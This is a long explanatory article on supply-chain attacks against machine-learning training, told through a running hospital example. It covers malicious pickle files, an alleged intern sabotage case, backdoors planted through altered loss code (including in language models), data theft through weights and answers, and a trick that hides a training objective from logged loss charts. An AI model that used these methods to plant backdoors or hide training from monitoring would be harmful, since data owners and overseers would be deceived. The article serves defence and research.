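Attackers have put malicious code in model weights files. Many of these files use Python's pickle format, which allows code to run when a program opens the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier studies that found malicious pickle models in circulation, including some that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

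The hospitals should therefore treat a downloaded model as part of the training code. The start-up should put the publisher's files into the image that everyone reviews and hashes. If the script downloads them when training starts, the publisher, or anyone who has taken over the publisher's account, can change them after the review.

### An insider

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside a company's model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources and that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July. ByteDance said this had not affected its official projects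 or other business.

The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. According to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also had to forfeit his wages. ByteDance appealed, and iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

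The two sides disagree about what Tian did. He admits that he had GPT write a program to stop or stall another intern's training jobs. In *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026), he says that he did this by hand, about five times in ten days, and that it was not "poisoning". He says he was retaliating because the other intern had been stopping people's programs.

Five named former colleagues tell a very different story in a statement published in October 2026. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their allegations, which run from March to July 2024 and concern two projects, one of them a video generator. They say that he altered several parts of the training loop:

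- **The data loader.** The order of the examples came to depend on the current time, so nobody could repeat a failed run exactly to find out what had gone wrong.
- **The optimiser.** It moved the weights in the direction that raises the loss, which means computing θ + ηg instead of θ − ηg.
- **The logs.** The code doubled the size of the steps while the logs went on showing normal values.
- **The links between machines.** Very occasionally, one machine skipped the point at which all the machines synchronise, and the whole run froze.

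These are one side's claims, and Tian had not publicly answered the technical details when Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) covered them in mid-October.

The colleagues say they spent months looking for the cause, since a fault that comes and goes on a few machines looks much like bad hardware. On 30 July a team member checking a troublesome machine noticed strange changes in its installed copy of PyTorch. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder.

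If that account is right, a review of the project's own code would have missed the altered sampler, because the change was in a library on one machine. Pinning would also have missed it if he made the change after installation. In the hospital example, this is the case where the agreed code is harmless but different code runs. A measurement that covered the library files would have exposed the altered copy when the enclave loaded it. It would not catch a change that an insider at the start-up slipped into the code before the hospitals agreed on it.

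### Theft, sabotage and backdoors

The fake torchtriton package and some of the malicious pickle models stole credentials. The Ultralytics attacker stole one access token from the project but mainly wanted its users' computing power. The ByteDance case is the only one in which somebody set out to disrupt training, and Tian admits to doing some of this.

In none of these cases is anyone publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a model. Tian's former colleagues allege a "back door", by which they mean a way to send commands to the training machines through a shared drive. The attackers behind torchtriton and Ultralytics could probably have tried to plant one in a model, since their code ran on machines where people were developing models and could have altered other libraries there.

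A plausible reason they didn't is that stolen keys are useful immediately and a miner earns money the same day, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the attacker knows where the finished model will be used and can put the trigger in front of it. Someone who poisons a public package usually lacks that knowledge and access. The hospitals' start-up has both because it is building a tumour detector and will sell it to clinics itself.

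Somebody may also have planted a backdoor in a model this way without anyone noticing. Ultralytics users saw their processors running at full load, and ByteDance's researchers saw their training runs fail. A well-made backdoor would cause neither problem, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

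## How can training code plant a backdoor when the stored data is clean?

Gu and colleagues planted their street-sign backdoor by adding mislabelled pictures to the training set. If somebody did this to the hospitals' scans, each hospital could catch it by comparing the stored scans and diagnoses with its own copies. In 2020 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that training code can plant a backdoor without changing the stored files. The code makes mislabelled pictures in the server's memory and discards them after use. This was the first demonstration of a backdoor planted through the loss computation, which Gao and colleagues describe as a new type of backdoor attack.

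The attacker alters only the part of the code that computes the loss. The optimiser, the model's architecture, the learning rate and the formula for scoring a prediction all stay the same. The attacker has to know what the model is for, roughly what the data looks like and which architectures the user might choose, but doesn't see the data, the training run or the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore call the attack *blind*. In the hospitals' case, a library supplier would be a blind attacker. The start-up would find the attack easier because it keeps a copy of the model and can check whether the backdoor worked.

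### A second loss on the same batch

Take the backdoor that makes the tumour detector miss tumours in scans with a bright corner mark. The altered code first computes the ordinary loss on a batch, ℓ₀ = L(θ(x), y). It then copies the scans in memory, adds the mark to the copies to get x*, and labels them all "no tumour" to get y*. It runs the model on the copies and computes a second loss, ℓ₁ = L(θ(x*), y*), which is large if the model still finds tumours in the marked scans. Finally, it combines the two and returns a single number:

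ℓ = α₀ℓ₀ + α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂

The coefficients α₀, α₁ and α₂ weight each loss. The third loss, ℓ₂, is optional and trains the model to evade tools that scan finished models for backdoors.

The rest of the training code receives a single loss value, as it would in normal training, and the unmodified optimiser installs the backdoor by minimising it. A scan with a tumour and its marked copy differ only in the mark, but the loss on the original is low when the model answers "tumour", while the loss on the copy is low when it answers "no tumour". The model can make both losses low only by learning to react to the mark.

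The code that adds the mark works on any scan, so the attacker can write it in advance, but they still need some idea of what the data looks like to choose a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that white pixels make a poor trigger for photos of the Arctic. A bright corner mark would also be a poor trigger if the hospitals' scanners already printed one there, because the detector would miss tumours in ordinary scans and somebody would notice.

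### Choosing the coefficients at run time

If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. If it is too large, the model gets worse at finding tumours, and the hospitals might reject it. The right value depends on the data and the model. An attacker who controls the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to send the code without seeing how well any of them work.

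There may also be no fixed coefficients that work for the whole run. Sener and Koltun (2018) argue in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that adding up losses with fixed coefficients makes sense only if the tasks don't compete. The main task and the backdoor task compete because they require different answers for the same marked scan.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore chooses the coefficients during training, using the *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012. The code works out the gradient of each loss separately. With two losses, whose gradients are g₀ and g₁, it looks for the coefficients that minimise

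‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖²

where neither coefficient is negative and they add up to 1. In other words, it finds the shortest arrow that a weighted average of the two gradients can make.

Désidéri showed, and Sener and Koltun restate, that a small enough step against the shortest arrow lowers both losses unless the arrow's length is zero, in which case no small step gives a first-order improvement in both. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes the same algorithm as a search for the step that makes the smallest improvement across tasks as large as possible.

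Take a model with only two weights. Suppose that on some batch the main loss has the gradient g₀ = (1, 0) and the backdoor loss has g₁ = (0, 2). For two losses, Sener and Koltun give a formula for the best coefficient:

α₀ = (g₁ − g₀)·g₁ / ‖g₀ − g₁‖² = (−1, 2)·(0, 2) / (1 + 4) = 4/5 = 0.8

So α₁ is 0.2, and the combined gradient is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4).

A small step of size η against the combined gradient lowers each loss by about η times the dot product of that loss's gradient and the combined gradient. The dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the main loss and 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the backdoor loss, so both fall at the same rate. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the combined gradient would have been (0.5, 1). The main loss would then have fallen at a rate of 0.5 and the backdoor loss at a rate of 2, so the model would have learned the backdoor four times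 as fast as the diagnoses.

In that example, any nonzero coefficients lower both losses. This is no longer true when the gradients conflict. Suppose the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1) and the attacker fixes the coefficients at 0.4 for the main loss and 0.6 for the backdoor. The combined gradient is (−0.2, 0.6), and a step against it raises the main loss at a rate of 0.2. MGDA would set the coefficients to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives (0.2, 0.4) and lowers both losses at a rate of 0.2.

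The guarantee covers one small step on one batch. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* cites a 2022 result that MGDA can fail to converge when it uses gradients from random batches, as this attack does. The evidence that the attack works is therefore experimental.

The experiments also suggest that fixed coefficients work better than the theory implies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read handwritten two-digit numbers, a simplified version of automatic cheque reading, and planted two backdoors in it. One trigger makes the model add the digits, so it reads 73 as 10, and the other makes it multiply them, so it reads 73 as 21.

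| Training | Reads the number | Adds the digits when triggered | Multiplies the digits when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 9.59% | 0.99% |
| Equal fixed coefficients | 94.48% | 93.13% | 94.03% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.17% | 95.47% |

(The clean model "adds" nearly 10% of the time because a number below ten is the sum of its own digits.)

With equal coefficients, both backdoors worked and the model lost only 1.3 points of accuracy at reading numbers. MGDA removed that loss, which makes the attack harder to notice, but the attack was possible without MGDA on this easy task. The start-up could probably do without MGDA on the tumour detector too, by testing different coefficients on public lung scans before delivering the code. MGDA matters more to a library supplier, who can't predict what people will train with the library.

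### Hens, faces and Ed Wood

For the other experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used larger models and more realistic tasks. Each time, they compared a backdoored model with one trained honestly on the same data. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the honest model first and the backdoored one second.

| Main task | Trigger | Behaviour when triggered | Accuracy on the main task | Accuracy on the backdoor task |
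|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Pattern of nine pixels | Answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (pre-trained model) | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (pre-trained model) | Toy in the scene | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identifies a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
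| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object recognisers were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photos of 1,000 kinds of thing. The toy was an Android figure. During training, the attack code painted green and yellow rectangles on the photos to represent it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the backdoor on photos they had taken in a zoo. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by at most 0.4 points. The hospitals couldn't notice a fall that small, because they wouldn't have an honestly trained model to compare with.

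The face counter is more disturbing because its backdoor does a different task from the one its users wanted. Somebody might install such a model to see how busy a room is, not who is in it. It answers "1", "2", "3", "4" or "5 or more". When one particular pixel in the photo is off, the answer instead indicates which of four people is in the photo, or that none of them is. An attacker who can see only the published head counts could then learn whether a given person was there.

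An accuracy of 62% is too low to rely on for any one photo, though it is far above the honest model's 4%. This backdoor also requires more of the attacker than the others do. During training, the attack code has to identify which photos show the four people, either from information stored with each photo or by running its own face recogniser. Each of the four people also appeared in more than 90 photos, and a blind attacker couldn't count on finding their target that often in somebody else's data.

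In the film-review experiment, the attack code replaced a random part of each review with the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time, and labelled the result positive. A model without the backdoor already classified 53% of the test reviews with his name as positive, and the backdoor raised that to 98%. Nobody has to alter a review to trigger the backdoor. One test review included the words "even ed wood could have done a better job", and the backdoored model classified it as positive because it contained the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that a similar backdoor could affect models that screen job applications. An applicant could then benefit from it without knowing it existed.

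### What the attack costs in time and memory

A normal training step runs the model forwards once, to get predictions, and backwards once, to get gradients. The blind attack with one backdoor adds one forward pass, for the marked copies, and two backward passes, for the separate gradients that MGDA needs, making five passes instead of two. It also uses more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of each forward pass until it has computed the gradients.

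If the attack did this at every step, training would take more than twice as long. But "answer *hen* when you see this pattern" is much easier to learn than 1,000 kinds of object, so the attack doesn't need every step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give several ways to reduce the cost:

- The code can wait until the model is nearly trained. In the run from scratch on ImageNet, it did nothing until the loss had fallen below 2. It can also watch how fast the loss is falling and start when the curve flattens, which works without knowing the task in advance.
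- It can reuse coefficients that MGDA has already computed, which saves the extra backward passes.
- It can attack a fraction of the batches. In one version of the film-review attack, the code altered one batch in ten and replaced half the reviews in that batch with triggered ones, so the batch stayed the same size.

Attacking one batch in ten raises the total number of passes by at most 15%. In the film-review experiment, accuracy on ordinary reviews ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without this version of the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it.

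The hospitals could notice a 15% slowdown only if they knew how long training should take. This depends on the graphics chip, the batch size and many other settings, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many popular libraries have no published figures to compare with. Running out of memory wouldn't prove much either, because code without a backdoor also runs out when the batches are too big. The hospitals are training a new model, on a server they have just rented, with code they haven't run before. If the start-up told them to expect two weeks, they would have little reason to suspect that code without a backdoor could finish in twelve days.

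The extra passes leave a trace in the *computation graph*, the library's record of the operations that produced the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing this graph with a trusted copy at every step.

### When the model keeps learning

The hospitals may train their model further each year on new scans. This tends to weaken an ordinary backdoor, because the new data contains no triggered examples and the weights drift away from the values that stored the backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, adapted the blind attack so that the backdoor would survive later training. They split a set of small photos into five tasks, each with two kinds of object, and trained a model on one task after another.

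This version keeps the two main parts of the original loss, one for clean examples and one for triggered ones. It adds a condition that learning a new task must not raise the loss on any earlier task by more than about 5%. If it does, the code increases the penalty. Since the loss on earlier tasks includes the backdoor loss, this protects the backdoor along with the model's performance on clean examples.

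In one comparison across the five tasks, the altered loss had an average success rate of 92%, while three older types of backdoor averaged 73% to 75% and weakened as training went on. Average accuracy on clean photos was between 81% and 86% for all four. The comparison somewhat favors the new attack because its code runs during every task and can renew the backdoor each time. But Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training of just one task and puts the backdoor into the parts of the model that are likely to change least. That attack still had an average success rate of 90%, so a backdoor can last without being renewed.

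If the hospitals retrained next year with the start-up's code, they would do little to remove this kind of backdoor. Retraining with someone else's code would stop the loss from renewing the backdoor but, judging by the second experiment, might not remove it.

### When there is no stored data

Robots often learn in a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen after each movement. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, commonly uses a simulator. The simulator generates the training data during the run, so nobody can inspect it beforehand.

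*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers a malicious developer who subtly changes how the simulated world behaves. Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training process or could access the training machine's memory. Here the attacker only has to write the simulator, and people often use simulators written by others. The paper also reports the first backdoors to carry over from a simulator to real robots. A reviewer who read only the loss function would miss this attack, because the malicious code is in the simulator that supplies the data.

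### Language models

A backdoor is harder to notice in a model that writes text than in an object recogniser. Anyone who looks at the photo can see that a backdoored recogniser's answer is wrong, but the same article can have many acceptable summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, exploited this to train a summariser that writes a favourable summary of any article containing a chosen word.

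Nobody has written favourable summaries of all those articles, so the attacker can't supply the right answers the way they could with "hen". Instead, the loss passes the summariser's output to a second model, which classifies text as positive or not. Training adjusts the summariser until the second model rates its summaries of articles with the trigger as positive. Two smaller terms in the loss keep those summaries accurate and discourage positive summaries of articles without the trigger.

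With a summariser trained on about 204,000 BBC news articles, the share of positive summaries for articles with the trigger rose from 41% to 65%. A standard measure of overlap with summaries written by people fell from 41.7 to 40.2 for those articles and rose very slightly for ordinary ones. The effect varied a lot with the data. On a larger collection from 38 news publishers, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

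The 2021 paper mentions compromised training code as one way to plant such a backdoor, but its supply-chain experiments used poisoned data and models. A blind version would probably be easier to spot than the original attack, because the loss function would have to load a sentiment classifier, a second language model with over 100 million weights. A reviewer might well question why a summariser's training code needs one.

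In the film-review experiment, the attack code was in the model definition because the popular Transformers library computes the loss there. Users could therefore write their whole training script themselves and still get a backdoored model if the model definition they downloaded contained the malicious loss. The altered library passed all its unit tests.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* describes an attack that uses the same route against recent language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The altered loss trains the model on the user's own examples and also trains it to give particular replies to particular strange queries, so that the attacker can later retrieve the stolen strings.

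The newer attack also fixes a weakness of the 2020 attack, which returns a mixture of the main and backdoor losses that might look odd when plotted. The newer attack adds the backdoor loss and then subtracts a copy of it, so the logged value is the main loss alone. But the code marks the copy as a constant, which the gradient calculation ignores, so the added loss still trains the model as if nothing had been subtracted.

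In the main tests, on a model with 3 billion weights, the attack succeeded for more than 98% of the planted secrets on each of three tasks, and the model's scores on its ordinary work fell by less than 3%. Training took 13.8% longer and used 0.55% more memory. The reported loss was close to that of an honest run but not necessarily identical, because the hidden training gradually changes the weights, which affects the main loss later. If the start-up used this method, the hospitals could watch the loss for the whole two weeks and see the curve they expected.

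## How can training code make the model carry away the participants' data?

Even if the hospitals ran the start-up's code on a machine with no network and erased the machine afterwards, their patients' scans could still leak through the trained model, which has to leave the machine. Hur, Kim and colleagues describe almost the same situation in *DLBOX*, where a health start-up trains a model on a hospital's images in an isolated environment and takes away only the model. They argue that nobody can completely prevent this kind of leak. A working model has to depend on the data, and whoever writes the training code decides how. At the extreme, the code could skip the training and return one of the scans as the "model".

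Training code can store the participants' data inside a model that still works. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies an attacker who supplies the training code but sees neither the data nor the training run. The attacker later either gets the model's weights or can only query the model. The code has to store data in the model and also leave it accurate enough for the client to accept. Hospitals, for example, would notice if a model held their scans but couldn't diagnose anyone. Meeting both requirements is fairly easy, because a neural network can usually hold much more information than its task requires.

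Watching the network doesn't help either. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, point out that a company can block a suspicious connection, but it can't block a model's weights or answers without disabling its own product. (Their attack uses this route to steal training settings, such as the learning rate, and not the data.)

### Data in the weights

The simplest method is to train the model normally and then overwrite part of each weight with the participants' data. Song and colleagues' models stored each weight in 32 bits, 23 of which hold its digits, and the last of those digits hardly affect the model's answers. If the code replaces the lowest 18 bits with data, a weight of 0.3 ends up between about 0.297 and 0.305.

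One of their models, which sorts small photos into ten kinds, has about 460,000 weights. Its capacity is therefore:

460,000 weights × 18 bits = 8,280,000 bits, or about 1 megabyte

Filling all of this space lowered the model's accuracy from 92.89% to 92.75%. An uncompressed colour photo from its training set takes 24,576 bits, so the model could hold about 337 of the 50,000 photos, and more with compression. A text record of a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis takes only 800 bits if it fits in 100 characters, so the same small model could hold more than 10,000 such records. Song and colleagues also hid 70% of the training documents, in compressed form, in a text classifier with 2.6 million weights, which changed its accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points.

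A client who knows about this trick can defeat it by overwriting the low bits with random noise, which barely reduces accuracy. The hospitals could do this to every copy of the tumour detector before releasing it, but they would need to do more against code that hides the data during training.

For example, the code can add a term to the loss:

ℓ = L(θ(x), y) − λ·|corr(θ, s)|

Here s is a list of pixel values from the training images, one for each weight, and corr is the correlation between the weights and the pixel values. The setting λ determines how much the correlation affects ℓ. Training lowers ℓ partly by making the weights rise and fall with the pixel values. To recover the images, the attacker rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes black and the largest white.

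On the photo classifier, this method stored 455 greyscale images with an average error of 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. On a model that classifies faces as male or female, the error was 15 and accuracy fell by only 0.16 points. A tumour detector also chooses between two answers, so the hospitals should probably expect the smaller loss of accuracy. Adding random noise to the low bits would not remove these images, because each pixel is stored in a whole weight.

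The extra term looks much like a *regulariser*, a standard addition to the loss that keeps the weights small. But an ordinary regulariser needs only the weights, so a reviewer could ask why this one also reads the scans.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that leaves the loss unchanged. Before training starts, the code writes training images into the model's last layers, scaled down so that they don't disrupt training. At every step, it sets the gradients of the weights that hold the images to zero, so the optimiser never changes them and the other weights adjust to them. In its default setting, the method can store about 146 small colour images with a negligible loss of accuracy. The attacker can read them out in under a second.

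Kim and colleagues then processed the models in ways that companies often do before using them. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, which destroys data hidden in the low-order bits, left their images recognisable. So did removing 30% of the weights and then training the model further, although the images lost some colour and became noisy. The researchers suggest that reordering the weights might disrupt the attack, since the attacker has to know where each image is.

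They also gave the malicious code to 30 final-year software students as part of a face-recognition assignment. Five tried to inspect it and one found the malicious part, with help from an AI review tool. The students knew little about deep learning, so this is better evidence about a hospital's IT department than about a specialist auditor.

### Data in the answers

These methods all require access to the model's weights. The start-up gets them under its contract, but a library supplier doesn't, and might only be able to use the tumour detector as a clinic's customer. Song and colleagues showed that this access can be enough to extract training data.

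Training code can add made-up images to the training data, such as black squares with a single lit pixel, and encode the real data in their labels. The loss and the optimiser stay unchanged. Suppose that "tumour" stands for 1 and "no tumour" for 0, and that the code has to store a pixel with a brightness of 180. It rounds the brightness to one of 16 levels, here level 11, which is 1011 in binary. It then makes four images and labels them "tumour", "no tumour", "tumour", "tumour".

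Nothing in a black square suggests a tumour, so the model can get these labels right only by memorising them. The attacker's program can later generate the same squares again, submit them to the finished model, and recover the pixel from the four answers.

This method works but is slow, because a face photo of 50 by 50 pixels takes 10,000 artificial images to store and 10,000 queries to recover. Song and colleagues used 170,000 artificial images to store 17 faces in the male-or-female classifier, and its accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.94%. Seventeen is a small number, but leaking even one medical image would be a serious breach. The artificial images outnumbered the real ones three to one, so a hospital that counted the examples in each training pass would notice the extra ones.

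Later work greatly increased the amount of data a model can carry. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to output a whole stored example when the query contains a pattern that works as an index number. The paper reports hiding thousands of images in vision models and thousands of texts in a language model, while the models still performed their normal tasks.

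### Was this patient in the training data?

An attacker may already have a patient's scan and want to know only whether the hospitals trained on it. If all the training scans came from a cancer clinic, the answer reveals that the person was a patient there. Determining whether an example was in the training data is called *membership inference*. It works to some extent on honestly trained models, because their predictions tend to be more confident for examples they were trained on.

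Chen and Pattabiraman altered the loss computation and the model's structure so that an attacker can tell with almost perfect accuracy whether an image was in the training data. Their code hashes each training image and uses the hash to generate an image of random noise, which the model also has to memorise. An attacker who has a copy of an image can generate the matching noise image and submit it to the model. If the model gives the memorised answer with very high confidence, the original image was in the training data.

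The experiments used models trained on five sets of 12,500 images each, one of them showing colorectal cancer tissue. The attacker had to identify the training images while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand images that weren't used in training. When the models were trained with unaltered code, the best standard attack identified an average of 13% of the training images, or about 1,600 per set, and only 2% of the cancer images. With the altered code, the attacker identified 99.99% of the training images.

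Accuracy fell by an average of 0.77 points. The first version of the attack was much less effective, identifying 52% of the training images, because the noise disrupted the layers that rescale numbers inside the model. Chen and Pattabiraman fixed this by adding a second set of those layers just for the noise images, which visibly changes the model's structure.

The hospitals could test their model for this kind of leak before releasing it, but a standard privacy audit would miss the extra leakage. The audit queries the model with the training images, and it identified about 13% of them on both altered and honest models. The extra information is in the answers to the noise images, which an auditor has no reason to try. Chen and Pattabiraman also combined their code with a published privacy defence. On one set of images, the audit's success fell from 12.46% to 1.72%, which would have led the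 hospitals to conclude that the defence was working, but the attacker still identified 99.73%.

The attack needs an exact copy of the scan, because changing one pixel changes the hash. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest slightly modifying the images as a countermeasure, which the hospitals could do before uploading them. An attacker who expected this might be able to replace the hash with something that tolerates small changes.

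### Secrets in text

Suppose the hospitals also want a language model that drafts replies to patients, and the start-up *fine-tunes* (further trains) a published model on their old letters. The letters contain phone numbers, addresses and perhaps a few passwords. A language model doesn't easily memorise a random string it sees once, and an attacker who doesn't know the string can't easily ask for it.

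The model code described in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* deals with both difficulties. It assigns a number to each secret it selects and repeatedly trains the model to return the secret when someone asks for it by number. In one test, turning off the repetition cut the success rate from 99.75% to zero. The model also learns a check value for each secret, so the attacker can tell a real phone number from a made-up one.

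The main tests planted invented secrets in three sets of training data and counted a recovery only if every character was right.

| Task | Secrets planted (approx.) | Recovered exactly | Task score, honest code | Task score, altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing program code | 170 | 98.38% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Answering medical questions | 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Summarising emails | 850 | 99.08% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

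An earlier attack that used altered weights instead of code recovered none of them. The drop in performance on the model's normal task reached 6% for one of the other models tested.

Planted secrets might be easier to recognise than real ones, so the recognition step was tested separately on 18,302 real emails from the energy company Enron. It found 98.86% of the sensitive strings, and about 12% of what it picked out was harmless text. A clearer weakness is that the attack recovers a smaller share of the secrets when they make up more of the text, though larger models leak more. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, the recovery rate fell to 67% for a model with 3 billion weights and 85% for one with 8 billion.

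Four standard code scanners raised no alerts about the attack code. Two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed it 30 times in total without identifying the data theft. However, they were told to do a general safety review, and the instructions deliberately didn't mention backdoors. In one printed review, the model did rate the code's handling of gradients as high risk, but only because it might make training unstable. A specialist who followed up that warning might have found the attack.

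Checking the model's answers did not work much better. A safety filter blocked 77% of replies containing plain secrets, but only 6% when the code had trained the model to scramble the secrets. A filter that looks for odd words in queries had almost no effect, and an automatic search for the attacker's queries found none.

### Why the displayed loss looks normal

People who train models usually watch the loss on a chart. This attack hides its second training task from the chart by adding that task's loss to the total and subtracting a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two cancel out in the charted loss, but the model still trains on the second task.

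If h is the hidden loss and c is the copy, the code returns:

ℓ = ℓ_main + (h − c)

Since c equals h, the bracket is zero and the chart shows ℓ_main. But a constant has no gradient, so the optimiser receives:

∇ℓ = ∇ℓ_main + ∇h

Suppose the main loss is 2.1 and the hidden loss is 5.4, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.5 for a single weight. The chart shows 2.1 + 5.4 − 5.4 = 2.1, but the optimiser receives a gradient of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it raises a weight that honest training would have lowered.

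The hidden gradient could still show up later in the main loss if it made the model worse at answering medical questions. *Secret Stealing Attacks* measured this over 2,341 training steps and found that the two gradients were almost at right angles, so a step that lowered one loss barely affected the other. At the median step, the hidden gradient changed the expected fall in the main loss by about 0.6%, too small to see on a chart.

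The hospitals could instead record how far the weights in each layer move at each step, which includes the effect of the hidden gradient. The paper lists this as a possible way to catch its attack but does not test it. The hospitals would also need to know how far the weights normally move in a model they have never trained.

### Restricting access to the model

The hospitals can protect themselves most easily through the contract. If the start-up accepted a share of the fees instead of a copy of the model, and the hospitals ran the model themselves, the start-up couldn't read anything out of the weights. It could still query the model if it had an account or knew a clinic that did.

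A limit on the number of queries helps against some attacks much more than others:

| What the attacker wants | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| One 50 × 50 face from Song and colleagues' two-answer classifier | 10,000 |
| About 850 secrets from the email model, if trained on eight processors | 882 |
| Whether one known image was in Chen and Pattabiraman's training data | 1 |

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, recovering one face would take ten days, but an attacker could collect all the email secrets on the first day. A busy clinic might also need more than 1,000 queries a day for its normal work. The hospitals could also look for strange queries, such as noise images or a long series of nearly identical requests, and close the account that sent them. This would make bulk theft riskier, but the hospitals could easily miss a single membership query.

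### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much of the participants' data gets into the model, whereas limits on access leave the data there. NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose information is in a dataset. It guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any given training result by no more than a set factor, apart from a very small allowance. The usual method, *DP-SGD*, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total before the optimiser uses it. This makes it hard for the model to memorise anything that appears in only one record.

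Differentially private training worked against both of the recent attacks on training records. In *Secret Stealing Attacks*, it cut the recovery rate to zero, even at a setting where one record could change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to about 55, which is a loose theoretical guarantee. But it also removed more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. Chen and Pattabiraman found that capping the gradients, even without adding noise, cut their attacker's success to 4.74%, while accuracy fell by 14%.

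The performance lost to differential privacy may shrink. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorised training text in the model, though it still performs worse than models trained without such protection. Those tests checked for accidental memorisation after honest training, so they don't show how well the method would protect data from a hostile code author.

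*Secret Stealing Attacks* notes that malicious model code can detect DP-SGD and disable it during training. DP-SGD also protects only data that reaches the weights through gradients, so it would do nothing about scans that the code wrote into the low-order bits after training or into the last layers before training. For the guarantee to hold, the hospitals would have to cap the gradients and add the noise in code they trust, and use some kind of sandbox to stop the start-up's code from writing to the weights directly.

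They would also have to decide whether the guarantee covers each scan separately or all of a patient's scans together. If a patient has ten scans and the guarantee covers a single scan, that patient gets much weaker protection than the stated factor suggests. Protecting all ten together takes more noise, and with only three hospitals' scans to learn from, the detector might miss tumours that it would otherwise have found.

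## What can carry a backdoor besides the training script?

Suppose the hospitals have read every line of the start-up's script and are right that it is harmless. The model could still have a backdoor, because five other things shape it and researchers have planted hidden behaviour through each of them. The model receives the scans in some order, may start from weights that somebody else trained, and probably takes its structure from a library. A compiler then turns it into a program that clinics can run. Each hospital also depends on scans from the other two.

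### The order of the scans

Training normally feeds examples to the model in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by controlling which examples the model saw and when, using only genuine images with their usual labels.

Order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. Take a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. Scan A pulls it towards 1, scan B pulls it towards −1, and each step moves it halfway to where the scan is pulling:

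- A, then B: 0 → 0.5 → −0.25
- B, then A: 0 → −0.5 → 0.25

The same two scans leave the weight on opposite sides of zero. For a whole pass over the data, Shumailov and colleagues give the final weights as approximately

θ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights θ, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second covers every pair in which batch k came before batch j, so it depends on the order. In the example, η is 0.5 and the first sum is zero, so the result of −0.25 or 0.25 comes entirely from the second term. At a small learning rate, any one swap has a tiny effect, but a pass contains many pairs.

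Reordering alone can ruin a model. When the attack sorted images by how badly the model was doing on them, a photo classifier that normally reached 90% accuracy fell to random guessing. The hospitals would notice that. Planting a backdoor takes more care:

1. **Work out the push.** As in the blind attack, the code makes mislabelled copies of some images with the trigger added. It computes the gradient they would produce but never trains the model on them.
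2. **Look for a clean substitute.** It draws 300 random batches of genuine images and computes their gradients too.
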